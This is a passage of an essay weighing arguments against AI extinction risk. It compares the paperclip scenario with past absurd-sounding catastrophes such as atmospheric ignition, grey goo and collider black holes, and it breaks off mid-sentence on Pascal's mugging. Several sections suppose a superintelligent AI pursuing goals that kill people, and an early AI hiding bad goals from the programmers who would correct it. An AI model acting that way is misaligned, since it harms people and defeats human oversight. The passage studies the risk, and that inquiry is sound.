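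LeCun gave fuller arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast. He said that people's own AI assistants would block manipulative AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which used language models to help analyse interviews from the podcast, compares him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for ever. The two agree about the present state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

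Across all the interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76% of their conclusions. Someone who says only "that is absurd" may therefore have a longer argument in mind, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, was harsher about AI doomsday scenarios in the Associated Press report of September 2026 that ABC News carried. He said the arguments don't "hold water", are "sci-fi", appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help AI companies to recruit. If the arguments don't hold water, they must contain a false premise or an invalid step, but he doesn't identify one in the published quotation. Calling them sci-fi is a judgement about what they resemble. The remarks about childishness and recruitment concern the people who believe or spread the arguments,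 who could have poor motives and still be right. He may have had more to say, since journalists often print only a sentence or two of an interview.

Yudkowsky compares criticism of this kind to a book review. A reviewer might fairly call a novel about an asteroid strike naive or apocalyptic, but we have to study astronomy to find out how often asteroids hit the Earth. He also warns people on his own side of the debate that anyone who has just learned about biases can find one in every unwelcome argument, and that "absurdity bias" is as easy to use against an opponent as "sci-fi".

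### Four kinds of silliness

Anders Sandberg, who worked out the Mercury plan with Armstrong, calls the wider habit the *silliness heuristic*. People look at the surface of a message, decide that it is silly and think no further. He distinguishes four kinds of silliness:

| Kind | Why the message seems silly | Does this bear on its truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | It is nonsense, defies common sense, has a tiny starting probability or lacks evidence and expert support | Yes, if somebody has checked |
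| Practical | It would make no difference whether it were true | No |
| Social | It is associated with low-status people or would make the listener look foolish | Very little |
| Political | Discussing it would do harm, few people support it or it breaks a taboo | No, except that a lack of informed support is weak evidence |

Sandberg thinks that even when people appeal to epistemic silliness, they seldom estimate a probability. They judge by resemblance, and mention the lack of experts mainly to end the discussion. He accepts that some ideas don't deserve investigation. Most of us would rightly refuse to fund a study of the risk from summoning demons, but an asteroid that might hit the Earth is worth a closer look even if the risk seems low.

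In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and says that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. If so, that is a good reason to be careful about how we talk to teenagers, but the students' depression is not evidence about whether the fears are correct.

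In an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She also says she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values, which is an objection to the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Her further complaint, that the focus on extinction distracts from more important problems, is about priorities and doesn't bear on how likely extinction is. Some critics believe that talk of extinction has caused the surge of investment in AI, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence of this and think that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

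Sandberg adds that silliness spreads to associated ideas. When Cambridge researchers announced plans to study threats to human survival, newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robots and wrote about a "Terminator centre". He notes that newspapers use such pictures even when researchers explain that the real danger is quite different. Readers who laugh at the paperclip example may likewise dismiss everything it stands for.

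### Where reasons run out

Perhaps nobody can do without judgements of absurdity. Scott Alexander defends them in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader objected. His main argument had been that the plan was absurd. But many people find AI risk equally absurd, and he takes it seriously, so he wondered whether he was being fair.

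Suppose, he says, he had calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget. This would count against the plan only if the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could study Saudi construction costs to check that, but he would then have to assume that there is no secret Saudi programme with amazing new building methods. His only argument against such a programme is that it would be absurd. Any further argument would rest on another assumption, so at some point he has to trust his judgement.

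He thinks it is fine in conversation to stop arguing as soon as the other person agrees. Nobody he knew thought Neom was a good idea, so he could stop at once. But people who disagree need more than that. When he was young, he read a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals. He found only sceptics who called the idea absurd and its believers morons, which didn't help him learn what was wrong with the studies. The paperclip scenario is also disputed, so a critic who only calls it absurd may please people who already agree but gives others no reason to change their minds.

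The problem is harder for someone thinking alone. Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer:

- Make predictions and keep score. If a third of the things you give a 1% chance come true, you are dismissing things too soon.
- Look again when someone you trust asks you to and gives you the facts.
- Occasionally check something thoroughly even though you are sure of it.
- Ask how the idea came to your attention.

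His example of the last is a random number between one and a million. If you wonder for no reason whether it will be 282,058, you can forget the idea immediately. Neom deserves more thought because the Saudi government says it will build the city, so a sceptic has to explain why a government would spend $500 billion on something impossible. Alexander's explanation is a megalomaniac ruler and officials who are afraid to object. He admits that this comes close to explaining away a belief by its motives, a method he dislikes.

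The test gives different results for the two readings of the paperclip story. Paperclips came to our attention because two writers wanted an example of a worthless goal, not because anything suggested that an AI would want them, so the literal reading is much like 282,058. The wider worry about powerful AI with goals that leave people out came from arguments about how such systems would behave, so a critic has to explain where those arguments go wrong.

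### The best case for dismissal

Alexander has also made a good case for ignoring arguments one can't answer. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes a friend who complained that people don't accept valid arguments for unwelcome conclusions. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that it would be a terrible idea if they did. He could probably out-argue an uneducated person on almost any subject, so if that person believed every argument they couldn't refute, he could convince them of almost anything. He had a similar problem with ancient history, where several rival accounts each seemed practically proven to him, although they couldn't all be true. He now trusts the professors in that field.

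Applied to AI, this means that a ridiculous conclusion is evidence of a hidden flaw in the argument. Suppose there are 100,000 ridiculous-sounding claims and only 100 are true. Clever people can argue convincingly for 90 of the true claims and 999 (1%) of the false ones. A listener who hears one of these 1,089 arguments should think its conclusion is 92% likely to be false, even if they can't find the mistake.

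This is a good reason to start out suspicious, but the suspicion should weaken as people examine the argument. If each careful check exposes nine in ten of the flawed arguments and none of the sound ones, about 100 flawed arguments and 90 sound ones are left after one check. After a second, only about 10 flawed ones are left, and an argument that has survived both checks is 90% likely to be right. The checks have to be independent, though, because if the checkers share a blind spot, the second check will miss the same flaws as the first.

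Critics have tested the paperclip argument in several ways. Gallow found a hidden flaw of the kind the sceptic suspects, but in the general claim about random goals, not in the reasoning about a machine that really does maximise paperclips.

The calculation also assumes that only one in a thousand ridiculous-sounding claims is true. If one in a hundred is true, a convincing argument for such a claim is 48% likely to be right before anyone checks it. So the sceptic needs a reason to set the starting probability so low, and unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason.

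*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, a 2023 LessWrong post, tries to supply such reasons for a sceptic called Bob, who is arguing with a believer called Alice. Bob first points out that the total value of what people consume has grown for 12,000 years, and that extinction would break this trend. He adds that Alice is relying on a theory, and theories often fail in unexpected ways, whereas this trend has survived many disasters.

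Readers found several problems with the trend. It measures production, so a solar system full of machines making paperclips could continue it without any people. The post's fitted curve also breaks down in 2047 and gives no predictions after that, as the post acknowledges. And every civilisation that looks back over its history will find that it has never died out.

Bob's next reason explains why "sci-fi" might be a fair complaint. People hear about an idea either because it is good or because it makes a good story. Imagine 100 good ideas and 900 bad ones, with a tenth of each appearing in science fiction. If Bob hears of all the good ideas and of everything in science fiction, the ideas that reach him are:

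| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| In science fiction | 10 | 90 |
| Not in science fiction | 90 | 0 |

All of the other ideas Bob hears are good, but only 10% of the science fiction ones are. However, 10% of the original 1,000 ideas were also good, so a science fiction idea that Bob hears is as likely to be good as an average idea. The link with science fiction only removes one reason to think the idea better than average, namely that Bob has heard of it. The paperclip maximiser also reached the public through a philosophy paper and a mailing list, so Bob would have to show that people spread it mainly because it is a good story.

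Bob also discounts what Alice says because she would gain from persuading him. She gets donations or status even if the risk is small, and his help might save her life if it is large. It is reasonable to discount her claims, but he should do the same for the other side. Kahn observes that LeCun opposed new rules for AI while working for Meta, which had released many of its most advanced models freely. After making these discounts, Bob still has to look at the arguments.

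Several readers made this point more generally. They thought Bob's reasons were sensible for deciding whether to look into AI risk, but that someone who has studied the technical arguments should rely mostly on those. The post's author gave the heuristics more weight and still ended up worried. The author estimated that Yudkowsky's account of AI would imply a risk of about 99%, then lowered this to roughly 60% to allow for the ways theories fail. The 60% combined a 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right with a 40% chance that he is wrong but AI destroys us for some other reason. The author hadn't yet studied how often such gut reactions had been right in the past, but expected that they mostly had been and that the exceptions would persuade people to look more closely at AI.

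## What happened when other absurd-sounding catastrophes were examined

History offers some evidence of how often such gut reactions are right. At least three other runaway catastrophes sounded absurd to many people until somebody did the calculations: a nuclear explosion that sets fire to the atmosphere, tiny machines that eat the biosphere, and a particle collider that makes a black hole or a lump of "strange matter". None of them has happened, so the people who dismissed them have been right so far. But they may just have been lucky, and the calculations help us judge whether they had good reason to be dismissive.

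### Setting fire to the air

Physicists working on the atomic bomb realised that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might make the neighbouring air fuse too, and so on around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

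By the first test, in July 1945, people were joking about the danger. Enrico Fermi reportedly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. James Conant had heard people joking about it a few minutes before the explosion. When the flash went on for seconds, he thought for a moment that the catastrophe had really happened.

Physicists had by then found persuasive reasons why it couldn't. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a report of August 1946, a year after the test. A fire spreads only if the burning material gains heat faster than it loses it. In very hot air, nitrogen fusion supplies the energy and fast-moving electrons radiate it away. The report therefore compares the two rates:

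safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

The fire can spread only if this falls below 1. The three physicists chose the most dangerous value wherever they were unsure of a number. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide.

Even so, the losses were always larger than the gains. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and at roughly 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. But the reaction would need a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius at that temperature. To heat it, a bomb would have to fission more than a million kilograms of material with perfect efficiency, while the core of the 1945 test bomb weighed about six kilograms. In such a large volume, light would also pick up energy from the hot electrons on its way out, which would cool the air faster.

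The report ends less confidently than it begins. It concludes that it would be "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but that a "distant possibility" of "some other less simple mode of burning" remains. The three physicists called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

That work came much later. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley asked for someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer, and other physicists responded with scorn. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory published a fuller analysis, which ruled out a spreading explosion in the air or the oceans. The oceans would need twenty times their actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a 20-million-megatonne bomb to set it off. In a 1991 interview quoted by a Physics Forums user, undefined314, Hans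 Bethe said Konopinski had shown that the fire was "incredibly impossible".

A few physicists examined the danger in some fairly short papers. Their energy balance was a good reason to laugh at the idea. People who laughed only because air doesn't burn like that were right by luck, since by the same instinct they would have rejected a bomb that could destroy a city with a few kilograms of metal. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, saw another risk in unexplained confidence. Before an underwater test in 1946, he warned that the public might turn against science altogether if it learned that scientists had relied on a flimsy safety argument.

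### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea of building things atom by atom, gave the second warning in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined tiny artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. It resembles the paperclip story more closely than the other two cases do, because the machines would turn living things into copies of themselves without any ill will.

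Many scientists thought Drexler's machines "so self-evidently absurd as not to be worth considering", according to Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. That is a strong claim, since bacteria already copy themselves, the fastest in 15 to 20 minutes. But each kind of bacterium can digest only certain things, under the right conditions, while Drexler's machines would have to digest nearly everything.

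*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) analyses what would limit such machines. Robert Freitas, the engineer who had designed the 500-tonne space probe twenty years earlier, estimated that the simplest suitable machine would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed the doubling, the descendants of one machine could use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

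Distance would slow them only if they started from one place. From there, carried by the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the globe. If somebody released them at many sites at once, they would need six hours with 10,000 evenly spaced sites, or 40 minutes with a million.

Waste heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas assumes that turning living matter into machines releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, so the total is around 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth's surface warms by only 4°C, it can get rid of about 10¹⁶ extra watts, and the conversion takes

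5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 20 months. Faster machines would make the planet hotter and so give themselves away sooner. They could finish in about two weeks if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, but beyond that the living things they feed on would boil.

This result is reassuring only under certain assumptions. Machines a thousand times more efficient could finish in under 20 minutes without boiling anything, though nobody knows how to design them. Freitas also considers airborne machines that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. Instruments would first detect these at 1% of the number needed to black out the sky, and they could reach 100% about three and a half hours later. He proposes dropping defensive nanorobots with nets from a million sites around the world, which requires technology as advanced as the threat.

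He concluded that people could detect every kind of attack he examined in time to stop it, if they were watching and had defences ready. He therefore recommended satellite monitoring, research on defences and a moratorium on experiments with artificial life in hardware. He was the only researcher on the study, and ten other people, including Yudkowsky, commented on it.

Drexler later played down the danger. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised a paper he had published that year with Chris Phoenix, in which they argued that machines that don't copy themselves can do molecular manufacturing more simply and efficiently. If that is right, manufacturers have no reason to build machines that could multiply out of control. Drexler also complained that talk of grey goo had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from more serious issues.

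People who called grey goo absurd have been right so far, although there are better reasons to doubt it than the ones they gave. The self-replicating machines it involves don't seem to break any law of nature, but they would be very hard to build, industry doesn't need them, and their heat would probably make them detectable. A terrorist or a paperclip maximiser might want them anyway, but the maximiser would still have to get rid of the heat.

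### Black holes and strange matter

The third fear concerned particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999 a letter writer asked in Scientific American whether RHIC, a new collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, could make a black hole that would devour the Earth. Scientific American's *Worries about LHC black hole resurface* reports that the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that possibility in his reply but mentioned another theoretical one, strangelets.

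*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how a particle collider might turn the Earth into strange matter. The nuclei of ordinary atoms contain two types of quark. Strange matter has a third, and some physicists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. If it is, and if a collider made a small, negatively charged lump of it, the lump might attract nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet.

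The usual answer is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already hit the Earth and the Moon with more energy than any collider can reach, without destroying either.

This argument had two gaps. First, anything a cosmic ray makes moves very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a head-on collision between two beams can leave its products nearly at rest. The physicists who assessed RHIC allowed for this by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space, and put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. But they missed the second gap, observer selection, which means that our survival would look the same if we had just been extremely lucky. Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

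Fears about black holes returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, near Geneva, and opponents went to court to stop it. Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC* says it insults physicists to suggest they hadn't properly considered the risks, but also quotes a CERN theorist who thought the threat "too serious" to leave to an argument "among crackpots". A commentary in APS Physics stresses that no actual theory predicts the disaster. It adds that the writer's well-informed colleagues were all planning sabbaticals in Geneva rather than moving far from the collider.

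Giddings and Mangano (2008) spent nine months on the problem for *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They considered what would happen if such tiny black holes were stable, contrary to the standard view that they would evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stable black holes would usually start with an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, with no visible harm. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating, which is odd because physicists expect similar quantum effects to cause both.

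Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this odd combination could happen too, and asked how fast the black hole would grow. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short range. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity returns to normal:

- If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to do serious damage.
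- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made the same black holes in white dwarfs, which are dead stars dense enough to stop them. The black holes would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are over a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

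Others have tested the argument since. Plaga (2008) described black holes that would give off harmful radiation, and claimed that the evidence from white dwarfs didn't rule them out. Within weeks, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* that his scenario was inconsistent. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the safety analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful.

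The nine-month study was part of a wider review by a group of five, whom Mangano lists in *Black Holes at the LHC*. Nine months is short compared with the some twenty years it took to design and build the machine. The physicists who laughed at the black holes mostly had good reasons. But anyone who relied on the short answer, that cosmic rays do this all the time, was partly lucky, because experts took years to find and repair the gaps in that argument.

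### How much is "one in a billion" worth?

Ord and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the intergalactic calculations, draw a general lesson from the RHIC case. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, they mean that this is the chance if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

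where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose that the argument gives one in a billion, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in it, and that if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the experts' report. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake. With the same two assumptions about flaws, other estimates give:

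| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

The last row is a real example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano told a conference the odds were less than one in 10⁴⁰. A single argument can't justify that much confidence, because the chance that it contains a mistake is vastly larger.

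The chance of a flaw is, if anything, higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to those in the top journals. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Experts in the physical sciences make serious mistakes too. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatonnes. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

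If the argument is flawed, the true risk could be much higher than one in a billion but barely lower, whereas an estimate of 30% could be far off in either direction. Ord and colleagues also address the worry that their formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that we should take the original estimate at face value, the overall risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times that estimate.

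The weak point is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this risk is for the LHC, but think it would be overly bold to put it below 0.15% without a further argument. I think there is such an argument, because a mistake about white dwarfs wouldn't by itself put the Earth in danger. Space would also need to have extra dimensions, and the theory of evaporation would have to be wrong. Ord and colleagues themselves praise the study for arranging its arguments in layers, so that if one fails, the next still applies.

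The formula raises the estimate more for people who dismiss AI risk with a single argument. Suppose a critic puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion because engineers would test a dangerous machine before giving it power. If the critic is 90% sure of that argument, and the risk would be 1% without it, the overall risk is about one in a thousand. To get it down to one in a million, the critic would have to be 99.99% sure. The formula also lowers very high estimates. If someone's theory implies a 99% chance of doom, but they think there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong and that the risk would then be 5%, their overall estimate should be about 90%.

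### No white dwarfs for AI

The formula can't make up for the lack of comparable evidence about the paperclip scenario. Physicists could calculate how fast hot air loses energy, and they could cite the survival of old white dwarfs as evidence that colliders were safe. No settled theory puts a similar limit on the chance that training gives an AI a goal that leaves people out, or on the chance that its builders fail to notice. There is no natural test to rely on either, since we can infer little about what people will build on Earth from an empty sky.

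Grey goo is a better comparison because the most reassuring argument about it concerned what people have reason to build. Drexler and Phoenix pointed to a simpler and safer way to make the same products. Companies are deliberately trying to build very capable AI systems, so a similar argument about AI would have to show that the safe systems are also the most useful or the easiest to make.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the lack of firm numbers doesn't set AI apart as much as people think. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and risk managers often have to use experts' rough judgements. That is a good reason not to wait for precise probabilities before deciding. But rough judgements can't justify odds of one in a billion as a well-tested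 theory might, and hardly any published estimates for AI are that low. If an expert says 5%, a small chance of a flaw in the reasoning barely changes the figure. But another expert can say 0.1% or 50%, and nobody can calculate which is right.

A danger doesn't become greater just because nobody has put a bound on it. The air was no more likely to catch fire before Konopinski and his colleagues did their calculations than afterwards. But three harmless results don't show that the next one will be harmless.

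## Whether a low probability makes a scenario unworthy of discussion

Hardly anyone who worries about AI expects it to want paperclips, which makes a quick dismissal tempting:

1. The paperclip scenario is very improbable.
2. Very improbable scenarios deserve no attention.
3. Therefore the paperclip scenario deserves no attention.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise is easy to accept on the literal reading, but many experts would deny it on the representative reading. The second premise would be a problem even if everyone agreed about AI, because "attention" covers activities that require very different amounts of resources.

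### Talking is cheaper than acting

Someone who believes that a scenario will happen should think it more likely than not, but a lower probability can justify discussing it, because that takes only an afternoon. Research costs salaries, and action can cost a whole industry its profits, so each needs a different probability to justify it.

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a million. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is

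0.000001 × 8,300,000,000 = 8,300

The figure of 8,300 deaths is not a prediction but an average over a million cases, in which everybody dies once and nobody dies the rest of the time. The average is useful for comparing this risk with others and for working out how much it is worth spending to reduce it.

If a government will spend up to $1 million to prevent one death, preventing 8.3 billion deaths is worth $8.3 quadrillion. A measure that costs C and removes a share f of the risk is then worth its cost if the probability of extinction p satisfies

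p > C ÷ (f × $8.3 quadrillion)

With some invented costs and benefits, the thresholds are:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth its cost if extinction is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $10 million | 1% | 1 in 8.3 million |
| One-year halt to AI development | $1 trillion | 10% | 1 in 830 |

At a probability of one in a million, the research is justified but the halt is not. Different figures would move both thresholds, but the thresholds are 10,000 times apart, so only a large change would bring them together. Rejecting a halt as disproportionate therefore doesn't show that the risk is unworthy of study, let alone discussion.

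### How much checking a strange idea deserves

Sandberg proposed on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that the effort we put into checking whether to take an idea seriously should be proportional to how probable it seems beforehand, how important it would be if true, and how much future effort the check could save. Suppose one danger is a hundred times less likely than another but would kill 10,000 times as many people. If checking either would save the same effort later, the less likely one deserves a hundred times as much checking.

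Checking whether a scenario is dangerous can be worthwhile even if the check finds no danger. A few short papers on whether a bomb could ignite the air let physicists stop worrying about it. By contrast, Sandberg thinks most people would see little point in investigating whether nuclear war is dangerous, because they already know it is and would rather researchers worked on preventing it.

The rule also gives a reason to stop studying a scenario. If ten careful studies have not changed anyone's estimates, an eleventh of the same kind will probably save little effort. For the paperclip scenario, that favours experiments on how AI systems acquire goals over another retelling of the story.

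Sandberg's rule sets no lower limit. A commenter on the post suggests ignoring any risk below one in 7 billion a year, since even a danger that killed everyone would then cause less than one expected death a year. But any single safety argument may contain a mistake, so the commenter estimates that showing a risk is that small would take three or four independent arguments, each 99.9% certain.

### Agar's case for not waiting

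The philosopher Nicholas Agar made one of the more careful cases against worrying in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He accepted that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligent machine, but argued that this was no reason to delay AI because we should expect to find out how.

Agar distinguishes two kinds of unsolved problem. In January 2016 nobody could build a battery that would take an electric car 600 kilometres on one charge, but engineers had good reason to expect one if they kept improving existing batteries. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect a live Tyrannosaurus, which would require time travel. He thinks controlling AI is like the battery problem.

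His reason is that machines will become effective agents gradually, so an early AI with a bad goal will pursue it clumsily. If a system for studying cancer adopted the goal of causing it instead, it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and somebody would notice. Programmers could then rewrite its code, which can't be done with a badly behaved person. Later, a community of well-behaved machines could restrain the occasional bad one.

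Agar concedes that some risk remains and compares it to the risk of jogging. A run slightly raises your chance of dying of a heart attack that morning, but for most healthy people the benefits are worth it. Agar argues that AI might similarly help to cure cancer, so we shouldn't let "very improbable negative outcomes" hold it up.

Whether he is right about delay depends on how improbable they are. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A year's delay then costs a million lives, and is worth it only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

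1,000,000 ÷ 8,300,000,000 ≈ 0.012%

The delay has to lower the risk by about 0.012 percentage points. That is impossible if the whole risk is one in a million, but if the risk is 5%, it means removing only about one part in 415 of it.

Agar's reasons for a low estimate are weaker than they look. He argues that an AI is unlikely to form the goal of wiping out humanity, but a paperclip maximiser would kill people without having that goal. Correcting clumsy machines, like the testing Pinker appeals to, works only while bad goals show in a machine's behaviour, though an early, clumsy machine might be bad at hiding them. His case is therefore good if AI improves slowly and its faults show early, but much weaker otherwise.

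Agar also does not support the claim that improbable scenarios deserve no attention. He thinks it is good that some people worry about superintelligence, just as it is good that some worry about an alien invasion, but he objects to letting such worries slow useful work.

### Possible but implausible

The philosopher Luciano Floridi is more dismissive. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he told readers to "stop worrying about sci-fi scenarios" and called true AI utterly implausible, though not logically impossible. He sets out the argument at greater length in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022).

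Floridi thinks the word "could" misleads people. We have good evidence that an earthquake could happen in Japan. You could also be the first immortal human, but only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction, and you shouldn't plan your life around it. If we prepared for everything conceivable, we would also carry a wooden stake in case we met a vampire. Floridi believes a superintelligence "could" develop only in this second sense, and he compares it to Bertrand Russell's teapot, which nobody can prove is not orbiting the Sun.

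He is equally unimpressed by conditional warnings. He accepts that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but argues that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and that saying how bad either event would be does not make it more likely.

This logic is sound, and it answers anyone who argues that we must act because nobody can rule out a catastrophe. But Floridi can class superintelligence with the teapot only if he also predicts that nothing like it is coming. He made that prediction in 2022, writing that current and foreseeable technologies "have the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and that adding zeros together still gives zero.

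That premise isn't enough to support Floridi's conclusion. He himself argues that machines can now act successfully without any intelligence, as a dishwasher cleans plates without understanding them. A paperclip maximiser needs only that ability. If it can find and carry out the plan that leads to the most paperclips, its lack of understanding doesn't make the people in its way any safer.

The comparison with the teapot has also become weaker. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's chief executive warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He may be wrong, but he was talking about systems that companies are building and can test, whereas nobody has ever had an orbiting teapot to examine.

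### Testing a mere possibility

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a way to separate good uses of "could" from bad ones. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, wrote about nanotechnology, where critics and enthusiasts were both arguing from things that might happen. A *mere-possibility argument* treats an outcome as a reason for action only because nobody can rule it out. It has a negative form and a positive one:

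- A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so we should not do A.
- A can lead to B, and B would be good, so we should do A.

Such arguments are sometimes reasonable. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory holds a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still put it down, because he gains almost nothing by firing.

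But anyone can invent as many of these arguments as they like. Almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so might doing nothing. Hansson therefore proposes two tests.

In the *test of alternative effects*, we check whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. Insect-sized flying robots might help armies attack, but they might also prevent wars by giving countries reliable information about one another. If both effects are equally plausible and important, the possibility of attacks is no reason to ban the robots.

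The *test of alternative causes* is to check whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the action. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any useful new technology, including whatever would get the funding instead. We therefore learn nothing about nanotechnology in particular from that possibility.

The claim that a superintelligence might turn us all into paperclips passes the test of alternative causes, because this couldn't happen without a superintelligence. It does worse on the test of alternative effects, because a superintelligence might also save humanity from an engineered plague or a war. Bostrom made that kind of argument in the paper that introduced the paperclip example. If we know only that both outcomes are possible, neither gives us a reason to stop developing superintelligence or to speed it up.

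The same test applies to critics who point to the benefits, since the cancer-curing system that Agar describes is also imaginary. Hansson adds in a footnote that when the opposite effects are equally important, the test only cancels the original argument and doesn't justify the opposite conclusion. Countering "it might kill us" with "it might save us" therefore doesn't show that going ahead is safe.

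To get further, people need evidence that one outcome is more likely than the other. Hansson imagines a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him and replies that newspapers have said the same about eggs and milk. But about half of smokers die early because of smoking, whereas the dangers of the foods are quite uncertain. Similarly, the paperclip story describes what a superintelligence could do, but advocates of AI safety need other evidence to show what the systems people are building are likely to do.

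### Pascal's mugging

Taking small probabilities too seriously is also dangerous. An action's *expected value*, like a maximiser's expected utility, weights each outcome by its probability, so a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero.

Yudkowsky named the problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to bring back something better tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until it reaches 10¹⁸ happy days of life. Suppose that Pascal values the wallet as much as one happy day, and gives the mugger one chance in 10¹⁵ of keeping his promise. The expected gain is

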